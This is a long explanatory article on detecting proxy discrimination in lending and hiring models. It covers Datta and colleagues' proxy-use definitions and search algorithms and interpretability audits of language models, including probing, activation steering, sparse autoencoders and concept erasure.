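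One could still define proxy use from inputs and outputs by giving up one of the four properties, but losing any of them would cause problems. Without the explicit use property, a bank could consult the race field and be cleared. Without the preprocessing property, it could avoid detection by replacing the race field with a perfect stand-in. Without the dummy property, adding an irrelevant column to a spreadsheet could change the verdict. Without the independence property, an auditor could accuse a bank that lends on interest alone.

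Datta and colleagues instead applied the properties to the program's text. By their definition, *U* xor (*Y* xor *U*) has proxy use, because the part in brackets has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 0.5. The program that returns *Y* has no proxy use. They accept that two programs that behave identically can get different verdicts.

Whether a cancelled use should count is debatable. Tschantz notes that Kilbertus and colleagues treat cancelling as excusing the use, because their test intervenes on a proxy and lets everything that depends on it adjust. The bank that cancels race has treated nobody worse, but it has built a step that identifies each applicant's race, and a small change elsewhere in the program could let that step affect decisions.

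By a common definition, a decision procedure is biased if changing the protected characteristic alone would change somebody's decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that whenever the data contain a proxy, one can construct two procedures that agree about every real person, though only one of them is biased in this sense. In the paper's version of a German credit data set, every unmarried person who borrows to buy a car is a man, so a lender could approve "unmarried car buyers" or "unmarried male car buyers" and lend to the same people. Sonna and Grastien propose their own definition, but they consider it unsettled when proxy use becomes discriminatory.

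### Searching the text

Once the definition applies to a program's text, a computer can search the program for proxy use. The algorithm goes through every expression, from single inputs up to the whole calculation. It computes each expression's value for everyone in a data set, measures how strongly those values are associated with the protected characteristic, and measures their influence on the program's output by swapping values between people. It reports every expression whose association and influence both exceed their thresholds. If an expression occurs in several places, the algorithm tries replacing each combination of occurrences.

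Measuring influence exactly requires comparing every pair of people, which for 48,000 people means about 2.3 billion pairs for each expression. A random sample of about 18,500 pairs is enough to estimate the true figure to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

The number of ways to split the program is harder to reduce. For a decision tree, which applies a series of tests and branches on the results, this number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, and any subset of them could be the proxy. With 90 inputs, there are about a billion billion billion subsets.

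Datta and colleagues tried the method on a decision tree that predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000, treating a "yes" as a loan approval. They had removed sex from the data, but the search found a strong proxy for it at the first branch, which tested the person's relationship status. The possible values included "husband" and "wife".

In the privacy paper, the investigators looked for proxies for marital status in similar data. Relationship status was again a proxy, so they deleted it and retrained the tree. The new tree contained a weaker proxy that combined age, sex and investment losses. Banning inputs one at a time is difficult because training can find a replacement, but here the investigators could see what the replacement was.

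The team also wrote a repair algorithm. It replaces an offending expression, or one near it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. When they planted artificial proxies in a model and repaired them, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the proxy's influence.

### Deciding which findings matter

A human reviewer, whom Datta and colleagues call a normative judgment oracle, still has to decide whether a proxy is wrongful. The reviewer sees the program expression that acts as the proxy, which helps considerably more than seeing only a disparity.

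In one example from the privacy paper, a model that predicted which Portuguese school students were likely to fail a class contained a proxy for alcohol use: whether the student studied very little. The team thought this was acceptable because study time obviously matters for grades. They would have been more worried if the proxy had been the father's education.

The other model predicted contraceptive use among Indonesian women so that a company could target advertisements. Its test for low education was a proxy for whether a woman was Muslim. The team considered this potentially concerning, although education might well be relevant to contraceptive use. Another reviewer could reasonably have disagreed, and the two sides could not have settled the matter from the association and influence figures.

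### Proxies made from parts of a sum

Linear models need a different search because they have so many subsets. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, made the problem easier by allowing even more candidates. Suppose a model computes a score *Ŷ* = *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *βₙXₙ*. A component of it is any sum

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *αₙβₙXₙ*

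with each *α* between 0 and 1. A component can therefore include all of one term and half of another. Association is the square of the ordinary correlation between *P* and the protected characteristic, and influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of *Ŷ*.

There are now infinitely many components, but they form a continuous space that standard optimisation methods can search. Each component can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length represents its variance. The closer the arrow points to the direction of race, the stronger the component's association with race. The task is to find the longest arrow within a cone around that direction. This is hard to solve exactly, so Yeom and colleagues also use an approximation that overestimates the length. The approximation can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing above the thresholds, the model has no proxy as they define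 it. Their searches took less than a second.

They first examined the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they trained a linear copy that explained about 80 per cent of the variation in its scores for 290,085 people. No component of the copy had both an association with race of at least 0.05 and an influence above 0.01. This is reassuring about the copy, but the original model could still use a proxy in the 20 per cent of variation that the copy didn't reproduce.

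Yeom and colleagues also let the investigator exempt one input if there is a good reason to use it. They exempted gang membership, which they thought was a plausible cause of involvement in violence. A proxy is then excused if it would no longer be a proxy without that input, provided it isn't much more closely associated with race than the input is. After the exemption, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. The calculation shows how much of the proxy use depends on gang membership, but a person still has to decide whether police should use that information.

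The second model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables. The search found a component of this model that combined 58 of the variables and had an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial make-up. The strongest association for any single variable was 0.73, so an auditor who checked variables one by one would have underestimated the problem.

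Another component in the same model had an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the score. Other variables cancelled most of this variation. Such figures need careful interpretation. Suppose homes average $230,000 in a lender's white districts and $170,000 in its equally large Black districts, with a standard deviation of $10,000 within each district. The lender scores each home by its value minus the district average, so the scores have no correlation with race. But the district average is a component of the score, with an association of 1 and an influence of 9, so it is a very strong proxy under the definition even though subtracting it removes the racial gap. As with *U* xor (*Y* xor *U*), the investigator has to decide whether a cancelled use counts.

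### The same rule, written differently

Datta and colleagues assume that the model's owner cooperates. The masked rule shows how much depends on this. The bank could rewrite it as follows:

- If the zip code is w1, approve applicants with high interest.
- Otherwise, if the zip code is w2, approve applicants with high interest.
- Otherwise, approve applicants with low interest.

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the test "zip code is b1 or b2" is gone. The tests for w1 and w2 each have an association of 0.21 and an influence of 0.31, the same as "zip code is w1" in the unrelated rule. The zip code itself again scores 0.5 on both measures, and every other expression has an association of zero. No choice of thresholds would both flag this version of the masked rule and clear the unrelated rule.

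A training procedure that splits off one zip code at a time could produce this program without any deviousness by the bank. The guarantee that the algorithm finds every instance still holds, because it covers only single expressions, and here the proxy is spread over two. Testing pairs of expressions would expose this rule, but a proxy could also be spread over three expressions or three hundred. The method does allow for some rearrangement, such as grouping the first and third terms of a sum, and Yeom and colleagues' components go further for linear models. Datta and colleagues left the general problem to future work.

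A neural network combines the difficulties of size and spread. One could write it in the simple programming language that the algorithm reads, but the program would be prohibitively large, and its expressions would mostly be weighted sums of other weighted sums. Datta and colleagues expected deep learning to require new ways to break a model into meaningful parts.

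## What do tools that read and alter a model's internals show?

A neural network has no readable expressions to search, but researchers can still use probes to measure capacity in its activations and steering to measure influence.

Steering a model matches Datta and colleagues' definition imperfectly. They measured influence by giving one applicant a value that another applicant really had. A researcher who steers a model chooses the size of the change, which may be much larger than any real application would produce.

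### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Suppose our bank trains a small network to follow the unrelated rule, which approves everyone in w1 and b1. One layer has four activations, one for each zip code in the order w1, w2, b1, b2, so an applicant from w1 produces (1, 0, 0, 0). A probe with the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) outputs 1 for every white applicant and −1 for every Black one, so it identifies race perfectly.

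The network's next step uses different weights, (1, −1, 1, −1), and approves anyone whose total is positive. We can test whether race affects this total by steering. The average activations are (½, ½, 0, 0) for white applicants and (0, 0, ½, ½) for Black applicants, so the vector from white to Black is (−½, −½, ½, ½). Adding it to the w1 applicant's activations gives (½, −½, ½, ½). The total is still 1, and adding the vector more times wouldn't change it.

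If the network followed the inferred rule instead, its weights would be (1, 1, −1, −1), and the same push would change the total from 1 to −1, so the applicant would lose the loan. The probe works perfectly on both networks, so only steering can show which rule a network follows.

A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers check for this by giving words random labels and seeing whether the probe learns those too. This check makes measures of capacity more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

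Experiments on language models have also found that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The parts of the model's activations that best matched the probe's weights often did not affect the model's answers. Altering parts selected for both their match and how active they were changed the answers 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as altering parts selected for their match alone.

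In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that gave only indirect clues, such as a language or a country. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Neurons associated with Asian countries and languages were consistently active when it made these errors. But changing them corrected fewer guesses than changing the less active neurons associated with explicit words for race. An auditor who looked for the most active neurons would therefore have picked ones that had less effect on the errors.

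### A mortgage model that approves both groups equally

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann used both kinds of tool on a lending decision by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model that anyone can download. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model had to answer with one letter to approve the loan or another to deny it.

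It approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers also measured the model's confidence, meaning how strongly it preferred one letter to the other, and again found no significant difference. The model approved more people as credit scores rose, so it wasn't ignoring the applications.

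Inside the model, the two groups did differ. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and subtracted those for the white name from those for the Black name. They averaged the result over all the pairs:

*μ* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*(Black name) − *h*(white name))

The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it before answering.

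The vector was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the racial difference grew roughly in proportion to the activations between those layers. Part of the final drop may also come from rescaling, which models of this type apply to their activations just before they produce an answer.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by steering 100 pairs of applications with multiples of *μ*. The model had approved 32 of the white-named applications. When they pushed these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24, at 40 times the natural difference, nearly all the approvals became denials. The same push in early or late layers had little effect.

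Steering in the opposite direction also did little. Pushing denied applications with Black names towards the white average rarely got them approved. This result doesn't rule out that the vector simply represents creditworthiness, even though such a vector might be expected to work both ways. The number of decisions that flip also depends on how close the applications were to the dividing line. If the approved applications were close to it and the denied ones were far from it, the same push would flip more approvals than denials, even in a model that responded to the signal symmetrically.

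### What a push of 40 times can prove

The steering experiment shows that the signal could change the model's decisions, but not that it did so when the model read an ordinary application.

On average, changing the name shifts the activations along this direction by *μ*. The experiment used shifts of 5 to 40 times *μ*. At layer 24, where *μ* is about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, the largest shift was about 40 per cent of their size. The matched pairs had already tested the shift that changing the name produces, and it led to 12 changes in one direction and 10 in the other.

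A signal could have no visible effect at its natural strength and a large effect at 40 times that strength for at least two reasons. One is that the model gives race a very small weight. Suppose the approved applicants all pass by at most 2 points and a Black name lowers the score by 0.05 points. Multiplying that penalty by 40 makes it 2 points, enough to turn all of them down. At its natural strength, the penalty affects only people who pass by less than 0.05 points. This model relies on race, but an auditor would need a great many borderline cases to notice.

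If Gemma worked like this, its confidence should have been slightly but consistently lower for Black names. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant difference in confidence, which is some evidence against a small penalty, though they could have missed a very small one.

The other possibility is that the push activates a part of the network that real applications never activate. Many units in a neural network output zero until their input passes a threshold. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with four inputs and two classes, A and B. One unit adds the first two inputs, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural example of either class.

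Suppose we add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to (0, 0, 1, 0), an example of class B. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5. That unit alone changes the network's answer to A. The network never uses this unit to recognise a real example, so a researcher who took the result as confirmation of how the network recognises class A would be mistaken. The average difference did not have to be scaled up to produce this result.

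In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often this happens in language models. They first planted hidden pathways in four models and showed that interventions could succeed by activating these pathways, which had no effect on ordinary prompts. In the unmodified models, when steering with average differences changed an answer, it did so by pushing units outside their normal range at most 0.2 per cent of the time for any model and task.

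This is reassuring about modest steering. But Liu and Chen used multipliers of no more than 5, on tasks that involved choosing pronouns, matching verbs to subjects and working out who received an object. Their check also missed at least 97 per cent of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. We therefore can't infer from their results what happens in a mortgage decision steered at 40 times the natural difference.

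### The placebo and the transplanted signal

Tripathy and Buckmann anticipated some of these doubts and repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group, to see whether any change of name would have the same effect. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it flipped far fewer approvals. They conclude that ordinary variation between names can't explain the main result.

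The placebo is good evidence that the model represents something that typically Black names share and typically white names don't. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the placebo vectors were much shorter than the racial vector, so multiplying them by 40 gave a much smaller push. A fairer comparison would scale them to the same length.

Other researchers have made that kind of comparison, with mixed results. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), vectors for various behaviours had a clear effect, while random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost none. But *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that three comparison vectors affected a Qwen model at least as much as the intended one. Their effects ranged from 0.612 to 0.665, compared with 0.544 for the intended vector and 0.175 for a random one. So even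 when a direction with the right label works, other directions might have worked too.

The second reply concerns the late layers, where the racial difference is largest but steering has little effect. To test whether that difference was just accumulated noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from four late layers and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a multiplier of only 10, so they argue that the late layers still carry a usable signal for race.

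Again, the vectors had different lengths. Multiplying a vector of length about 1,200 by ten gives a push of about 12,000, and layer 24's own vector was far shorter. A random vector of length 12,000 might also have flipped some approvals. Even if the late layers carry information about race, that shows only that the model could use it, and the matched pairs remain the best evidence about whether it did.

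The results also varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B both treated the two groups equally while showing a growing internal difference between the groups. In Qwen, however, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the reverse of Gemma, and in later layers. In Llama, steering often left the two permitted letters with less than half of the model's total probability. The flips weren't reliable because the model was then no longer really choosing between approval and denial.

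Tripathy and Buckmann also worry about what a model might do if someone tampers with it. Their steering results bear directly on that risk, because someone tampering with a model has no reason to limit the steering to strengths that occur naturally. But a bank hasn't necessarily discriminated just because it could be pushed into doing so.

### Looking for a feature that means race

Steering can't show whether the difference between Black and white names is about race alone or also about class. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés have the same limitation. Researchers often try to identify the contents of a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as amounts of many thousands of "features" and then rebuild the original activations from them. Its training encourages it to use only a few features for any one input. Researchers label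 each feature by reading the text that activates it most.

Tripathy and Buckmann applied ready-made autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, to four of Gemma's layers. They ranked the features by how much they varied with race after controlling for credit score, income and the other facts. None of the top features had an obvious racial meaning. The researchers suggest that the model may spread race across many features, or that the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

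Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success with two models from the previous Gemma generation. They gave the models hospital discharge notes, only 4.3 per cent of which mentioned race, and looked for the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. In both models, the top feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to mentions of cocaine use. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of incarceration and gunshot wounds.

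They then strengthened this feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients the models rated as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one. The models had to state each patient's race at the start of their answer, but their explanations never gave race as a reason.

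The objection about dose applies here too, because the researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature. But the feature's other associations make this finding more informative than one based on a vector alone. If a model represents "Black" and "incarcerated" with the same feature, it is easier to see how one could affect a judgment about the other.

An auditor should be careful with feature labels, which may not describe what a feature responds to in a particular kind of text. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that a public catalogue labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs. In hospital notes, it responded to replacement heart valves. Someone who searched the catalogue for racial terms could easily overlook a feature that responds to race only in loan applications. Failing to find a race feature in the mortgage model is therefore poor evidence that the model had none, especially since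 a simple average had already separated the two groups.

### When the model's view of competence varies by group

A model may also represent a legitimate consideration, such as competence, differently for different groups. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a vector for competence by subtracting a model's average activations for statements by novices from those for statements by experts. A typical expert statement was "I've studied this topic in depth for years." They could then score how competent a model took someone to be by measuring how far its activations, *h*, pointed along the competence vector, *e*:

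competence score = *h* · *e* / ‖*e*‖

To check that the vector affected decisions, they steered three models as they judged 111 résumés for an IT job:

| Model | Hired after steering towards "novice" | Hired without steering | Hired after steering towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

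The models responded to the vector, but that doesn't mean they normally used it to choose candidates. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones.

The researchers also gave the models work-related questions from 20 professions and added a sentence about the user, such as "I'm a woman". Competence scores varied with race, but not in a consistent direction. Gemma-2-2B scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Steering with the competence vector could raise or lower the reading level of the answers. That level hardly varied with the user's race or sex, but it did vary with income, so the income difference reached the output.

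Fuentes and Mueller's appendix doesn't support their claim that the hiring task shows the same pattern of internal differences without different decisions. Neither hiring rates nor competence scores differed significantly by race or sex. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the average competence scores for Black and white men and women all fell between 67.01 and 67.28. The evidence for a hidden difference comes from the questions, where users stated their race explicitly and nobody was deciding whether to hire them.

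### Reading race from a college

The mortgage study and the hiring task showed little or no difference in decisions. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) did find a difference, which makes the internal evidence easier to interpret. They created 197 realistic mortgage applicants and asked five open models what interest rate to offer each. One version of the prompt stated that the applicant was Black or white. Another instead named a college, either Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 per cent of students are Black.

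The table gives the average extra interest that the models charged the Black applicant, or the one from Howard, when the prompt also included income, credit score and other financial details. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Model | Race stated | College named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5 basis points | 4 basis points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
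| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

Cook and Kazinnik tested whether Mistral connected the colleges with race. They made a race vector from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", then measured how closely the model's activations matched it at each word of a prompt. The match was strong at the name of the college and weak almost everywhere else, which they take as confirmation that the model represents the college as a sign of race.

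This is a form of probing, so it shows what a model can infer, not whether it uses the inference. Mistral is also an awkward example, because it could apparently infer race from the college and yet barely act on it. Its rates differed by only 1 basis point when the prompt named a college and gave full financial details. Brigham Young belongs to the Mormon church and is in Utah, so a gap between the two colleges could also partly reflect religion or region.

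The researchers then used the race vector to narrow the gaps. They tried adding different small multiples of it to the activations for one racial group and kept the multiple that brought the two groups' rates closest together. For the larger Llama model, this cut the average difference between the colleges from 16.2 to 7 basis points. Across all models and prompts, the average reduction was about a third.

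If adjusting a model's representation of race shrinks a gap in interest rates, race probably had something to do with the gap. But the researchers chose how strongly to adjust it and for which group, and they tested the result on the same 197 applicants they had used to make those choices. With that much freedom, they might have narrowed some of the gaps with a vector unrelated to race. Tuning a random vector in the same way would show how much of the improvement was due to race.

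### Is a suppressed signal a proxy?

If Tripathy and Buckmann are right, Gemma carries information about race through most of its layers but has learned not to act on it. On the intentional account, that information isn't a proxy, because nobody put it there to pick out a racial group. It would be a proxy if a bank added the race vector to refuse Black applicants.

Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. When a model makes 409 approvals for one set of names and 407 for the other, there is no harmful practice to explain.

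On Johnson's historical account, the signal might be a proxy for race even while it has no effect on decisions, because past discrimination helps explain why some names are distinctively Black and why text about borrowers associates race with credit. But the borrower would still have no complaint about the decision.

Testing how closely the signal matches a racial group leads to a similar result. The signal might separate Black names from white ones almost perfectly, but courts consider that kind of match when a decision-maker has applied a criterion to someone. A European claimant would also have to show less favourable treatment. Hu and colleagues similarly argue from their experiments that a representation of race isn't inherently a problem and that bias depends on how the model uses it.

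The answer is less clear if the model does use race at one stage and then cancels the effect at another, because the definitions of proxy use differ on such cases. Datta and colleagues' theorem implies that no one can tell from the approval rates which kind of model the bank has.

To test whether part of the model relies on race, researchers could take the part of the middle-layer activations that carries race from an application with a white name and put it into the matching application with a Black name, keeping its natural strength and changing nothing else. If many decisions changed, one part of the model would have been relying on race while another part offset the effect. If hardly any did, the signal was probably unused at that layer. The smallest change Tripathy and Buckmann made was five times the natural difference, so their results leave both possibilities open.

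## Does removing the forbidden concept show whether it was used?

Steering shows only what a concept could do to a model's decisions, so researchers also use concept erasure. If deleting the concept and nothing else changes the decisions, the model was relying on that concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of this test for language models.

If the decisions stay the same after researchers delete the concept, the model may not have needed it. But the researchers may also have missed part of it, or another part of the model may have taken over its role.

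### Deleting a direction

Suppose our bank's network has a layer with only two activations, and all applicants from the same zip code produce the same pair of numbers.

| Zip code | Activations before deletion | Activations after deletion | Sum of squares after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | (−5, 10) | (−8, 6) | 100 |
| w2 | (11, −2) | (8, −6) | 100 |
| b1 | (−7, −1) | (−4, 3) | 25 |
| b2 | (1, −7) | (4, −3) | 25 |

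Before deletion, white applicants average (3, 4) and Black applicants (−3, −4). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so the direction that separates the groups is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). An applicant's position along it is *h* · *u*, which is 5 for everyone in w1 and w2 and −5 for everyone in b1 and b2. The deletion moves each applicant to the midpoint, *m*, which is 0 here:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *m*)*u*

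After the deletion, both groups average (0, 0). If the network followed the inferred rule by approving anyone with a positive *h* · *u*, all 200 white applicants would lose their loans. If it followed the unrelated rule, it could multiply the activations by −0.8 and 0.6, add the results, and approve anyone with a positive total. The deletion doesn't change that total, so no decisions would change. The test could also expose the masked rule without the auditor having to guess which zip codes to swap.

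Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that matching the averages is necessary and sufficient to stop every linear probe trained by the usual methods from doing better than giving everyone the same answer. Their method finds the smallest edit that makes the averages match.

But the last column of the table still reveals everyone's race. A network could square the two activations, add them and approve anyone with a total above 60. It would approve every white applicant and no Black applicant before and after the deletion, so a researcher who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use race.

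Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a full guarantee, but only under assumptions that include perfect reconstruction of the original activations. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can remove every trace of a concept without doing other damage, because a network could in principle store the concept in something like a cipher.

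Almost any damage makes a network worse, so researchers also need a comparison. Belrose and colleagues deleted parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B and measured its error at predicting text. The error was 0.69 bits per byte before any deletion and stayed there when they deleted random directions. It rose to 1.73 when they deleted parts of speech with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also defeats linear probes. The model clearly relied on parts of speech, but the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much.

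### Hiring models that looked fair until the prompt became realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured biases with matched pairs, then used deletion to remove them. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles.

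With a bare prompt, the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates and women. A later audit of 14 models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), found only one that favoured white-sounding names.

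The instructions against bias did not reliably prevent these gaps. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed them at first, but the gaps returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models. They computed a race direction and a sex direction at every layer from short invented scenarios, not the résumés. As the model read each résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions, much as in the formula above. The gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and were below 2.5 points in all.

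The edit also narrowed the gap when the only sign of race was membership in a college alumni network. The researchers compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The race direction came from scenarios, not colleges, so the narrower gap suggests the models had been responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

To check for side effects, the researchers tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and recorded how many candidates the models would interview.

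| Model | MMLU score before editing | MMLU score after editing | Interview rate before editing, realistic prompt | Interview rate after editing, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for the smaller Gemma-3. Every résumé appeared under both kinds of name, so raising white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would increase the overall rate by half the gap, or 6 points at most. Editing the sex direction may account for some of the rest, but the edit probably also removed something unrelated to bias that affected hiring. An auditor who only counted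 changed decisions would have attributed all of them to race and sex.

### Deleting income along with race

Researchers are especially likely to delete too much when the forbidden concept is correlated with a legitimate one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained text classifiers that did not use a particular concept, then trained probes to detect it. The probes did no better than chance when the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task. As the correlation between the concept and the task grew, the probes appeared to detect the concept, but they were using information about the task.

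Suppose a lender's network has one activation for race, which is 1 for white applicants and −1 for Black applicants, and another for income in tens of thousands of dollars. White applicants earn $60,000 on average and Black applicants $40,000. The network doesn't use the race activation and approves anyone who earns more than $50,000.

The group averages are (1, 6) and (−1, 4), so the direction between them mixes race and income equally. Deleting it moves a white applicant who earns $55,000 from (1, 5.5) to (0.25, 4.75), and the network now refuses the loan. A Black applicant who earns $45,000 moves from (−1, 4.5) to (−0.25, 5.25) and now gets a loan. In effect, the network now requires more than $60,000 from white applicants and more than $40,000 from Black applicants. The auditor would see these decisions change and wrongly conclude that the network had relied on race.

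LEACE would produce the same two cut-offs. To prevent every linear probe from detecting race, it has to make the average income reading the same for both groups, leaving the network with only the difference between an applicant's income and the average for their own race.

The auditor could avoid this by computing the direction from applicants who differ only in race, as Karvonen and Marks tried to do with their scenarios. The direction would then be (1, 0), and deleting it would leave income unchanged. But a probe could still predict race from income. When race and a legitimate factor are correlated, a researcher can't make race unreadable without losing some of the legitimate information.

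### When other parts of the network compensate

Deletion can also make a concept look less important than it was. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled some of a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found that others became more important. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar but noisy and incomplete compensation in the later layers of several models. If a lender's network can infer race from either a name or an address, deleting only one of these signals may not change its decisions.

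Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were active all along. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal, *λ*, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 other components contributed to the answer:

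contribution = baseline + *γλ*

A component with a negative *γ* is a counterweight, which always pushes against the signal. Of the 81 components, 68 responded clearly to changes in the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights.

Suppose a race signal adds 10 points to an applicant's score and a counterweight subtracts 4. Deleting the signal also stops the counterweight from responding to it, so the score falls by only 6. Those 6 points are the net effect of race on the score, but they understate the signal's own contribution. If the counterweight cancelled the signal completely, deleting the signal would not change the score, and the auditor would again have to decide whether a cancelled signal counts as a use of race.

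Researchers can make compensation harder by deleting the concept at every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did. Belrose and colleagues recompute the edit at each layer in order, because changing an early layer alters what reaches the later ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by disabling the main ones and checking which others become important.

### Making race unreadable can create new errors

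Even a perfect deletion could make a model less fair. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, start from the fact that if a model's activations have the same distribution in two groups, its decisions must too. Our bank would therefore have to approve the same share of white and Black applicants, even if different shares would repay. Let *π* be the share of a group that would repay and *e* the share that the bank gets wrong. Then

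*e*(white) + *e*(Black) ≥ |*π*(white) − *π*(Black)|

Suppose 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants would repay. If a bank approves both groups at the same rate, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. For example, if it approves half of each group, then even with perfect predictions it must refuse some white applicants who would have repaid (10 per cent of all white applicants) and approve some Black applicants who will default (10 per cent of all Black applicants).

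The team tested this on five tables of data about people and communities, and on two tasks of diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. In one version, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower positive rate, to widen the gap between the groups. The table shows the results for Dutch census data. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Group made unreadable | Group made unreadable only among people with the same outcome |
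|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe ranks people by group | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gap in positive decisions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| How well the model ranks people by outcome | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

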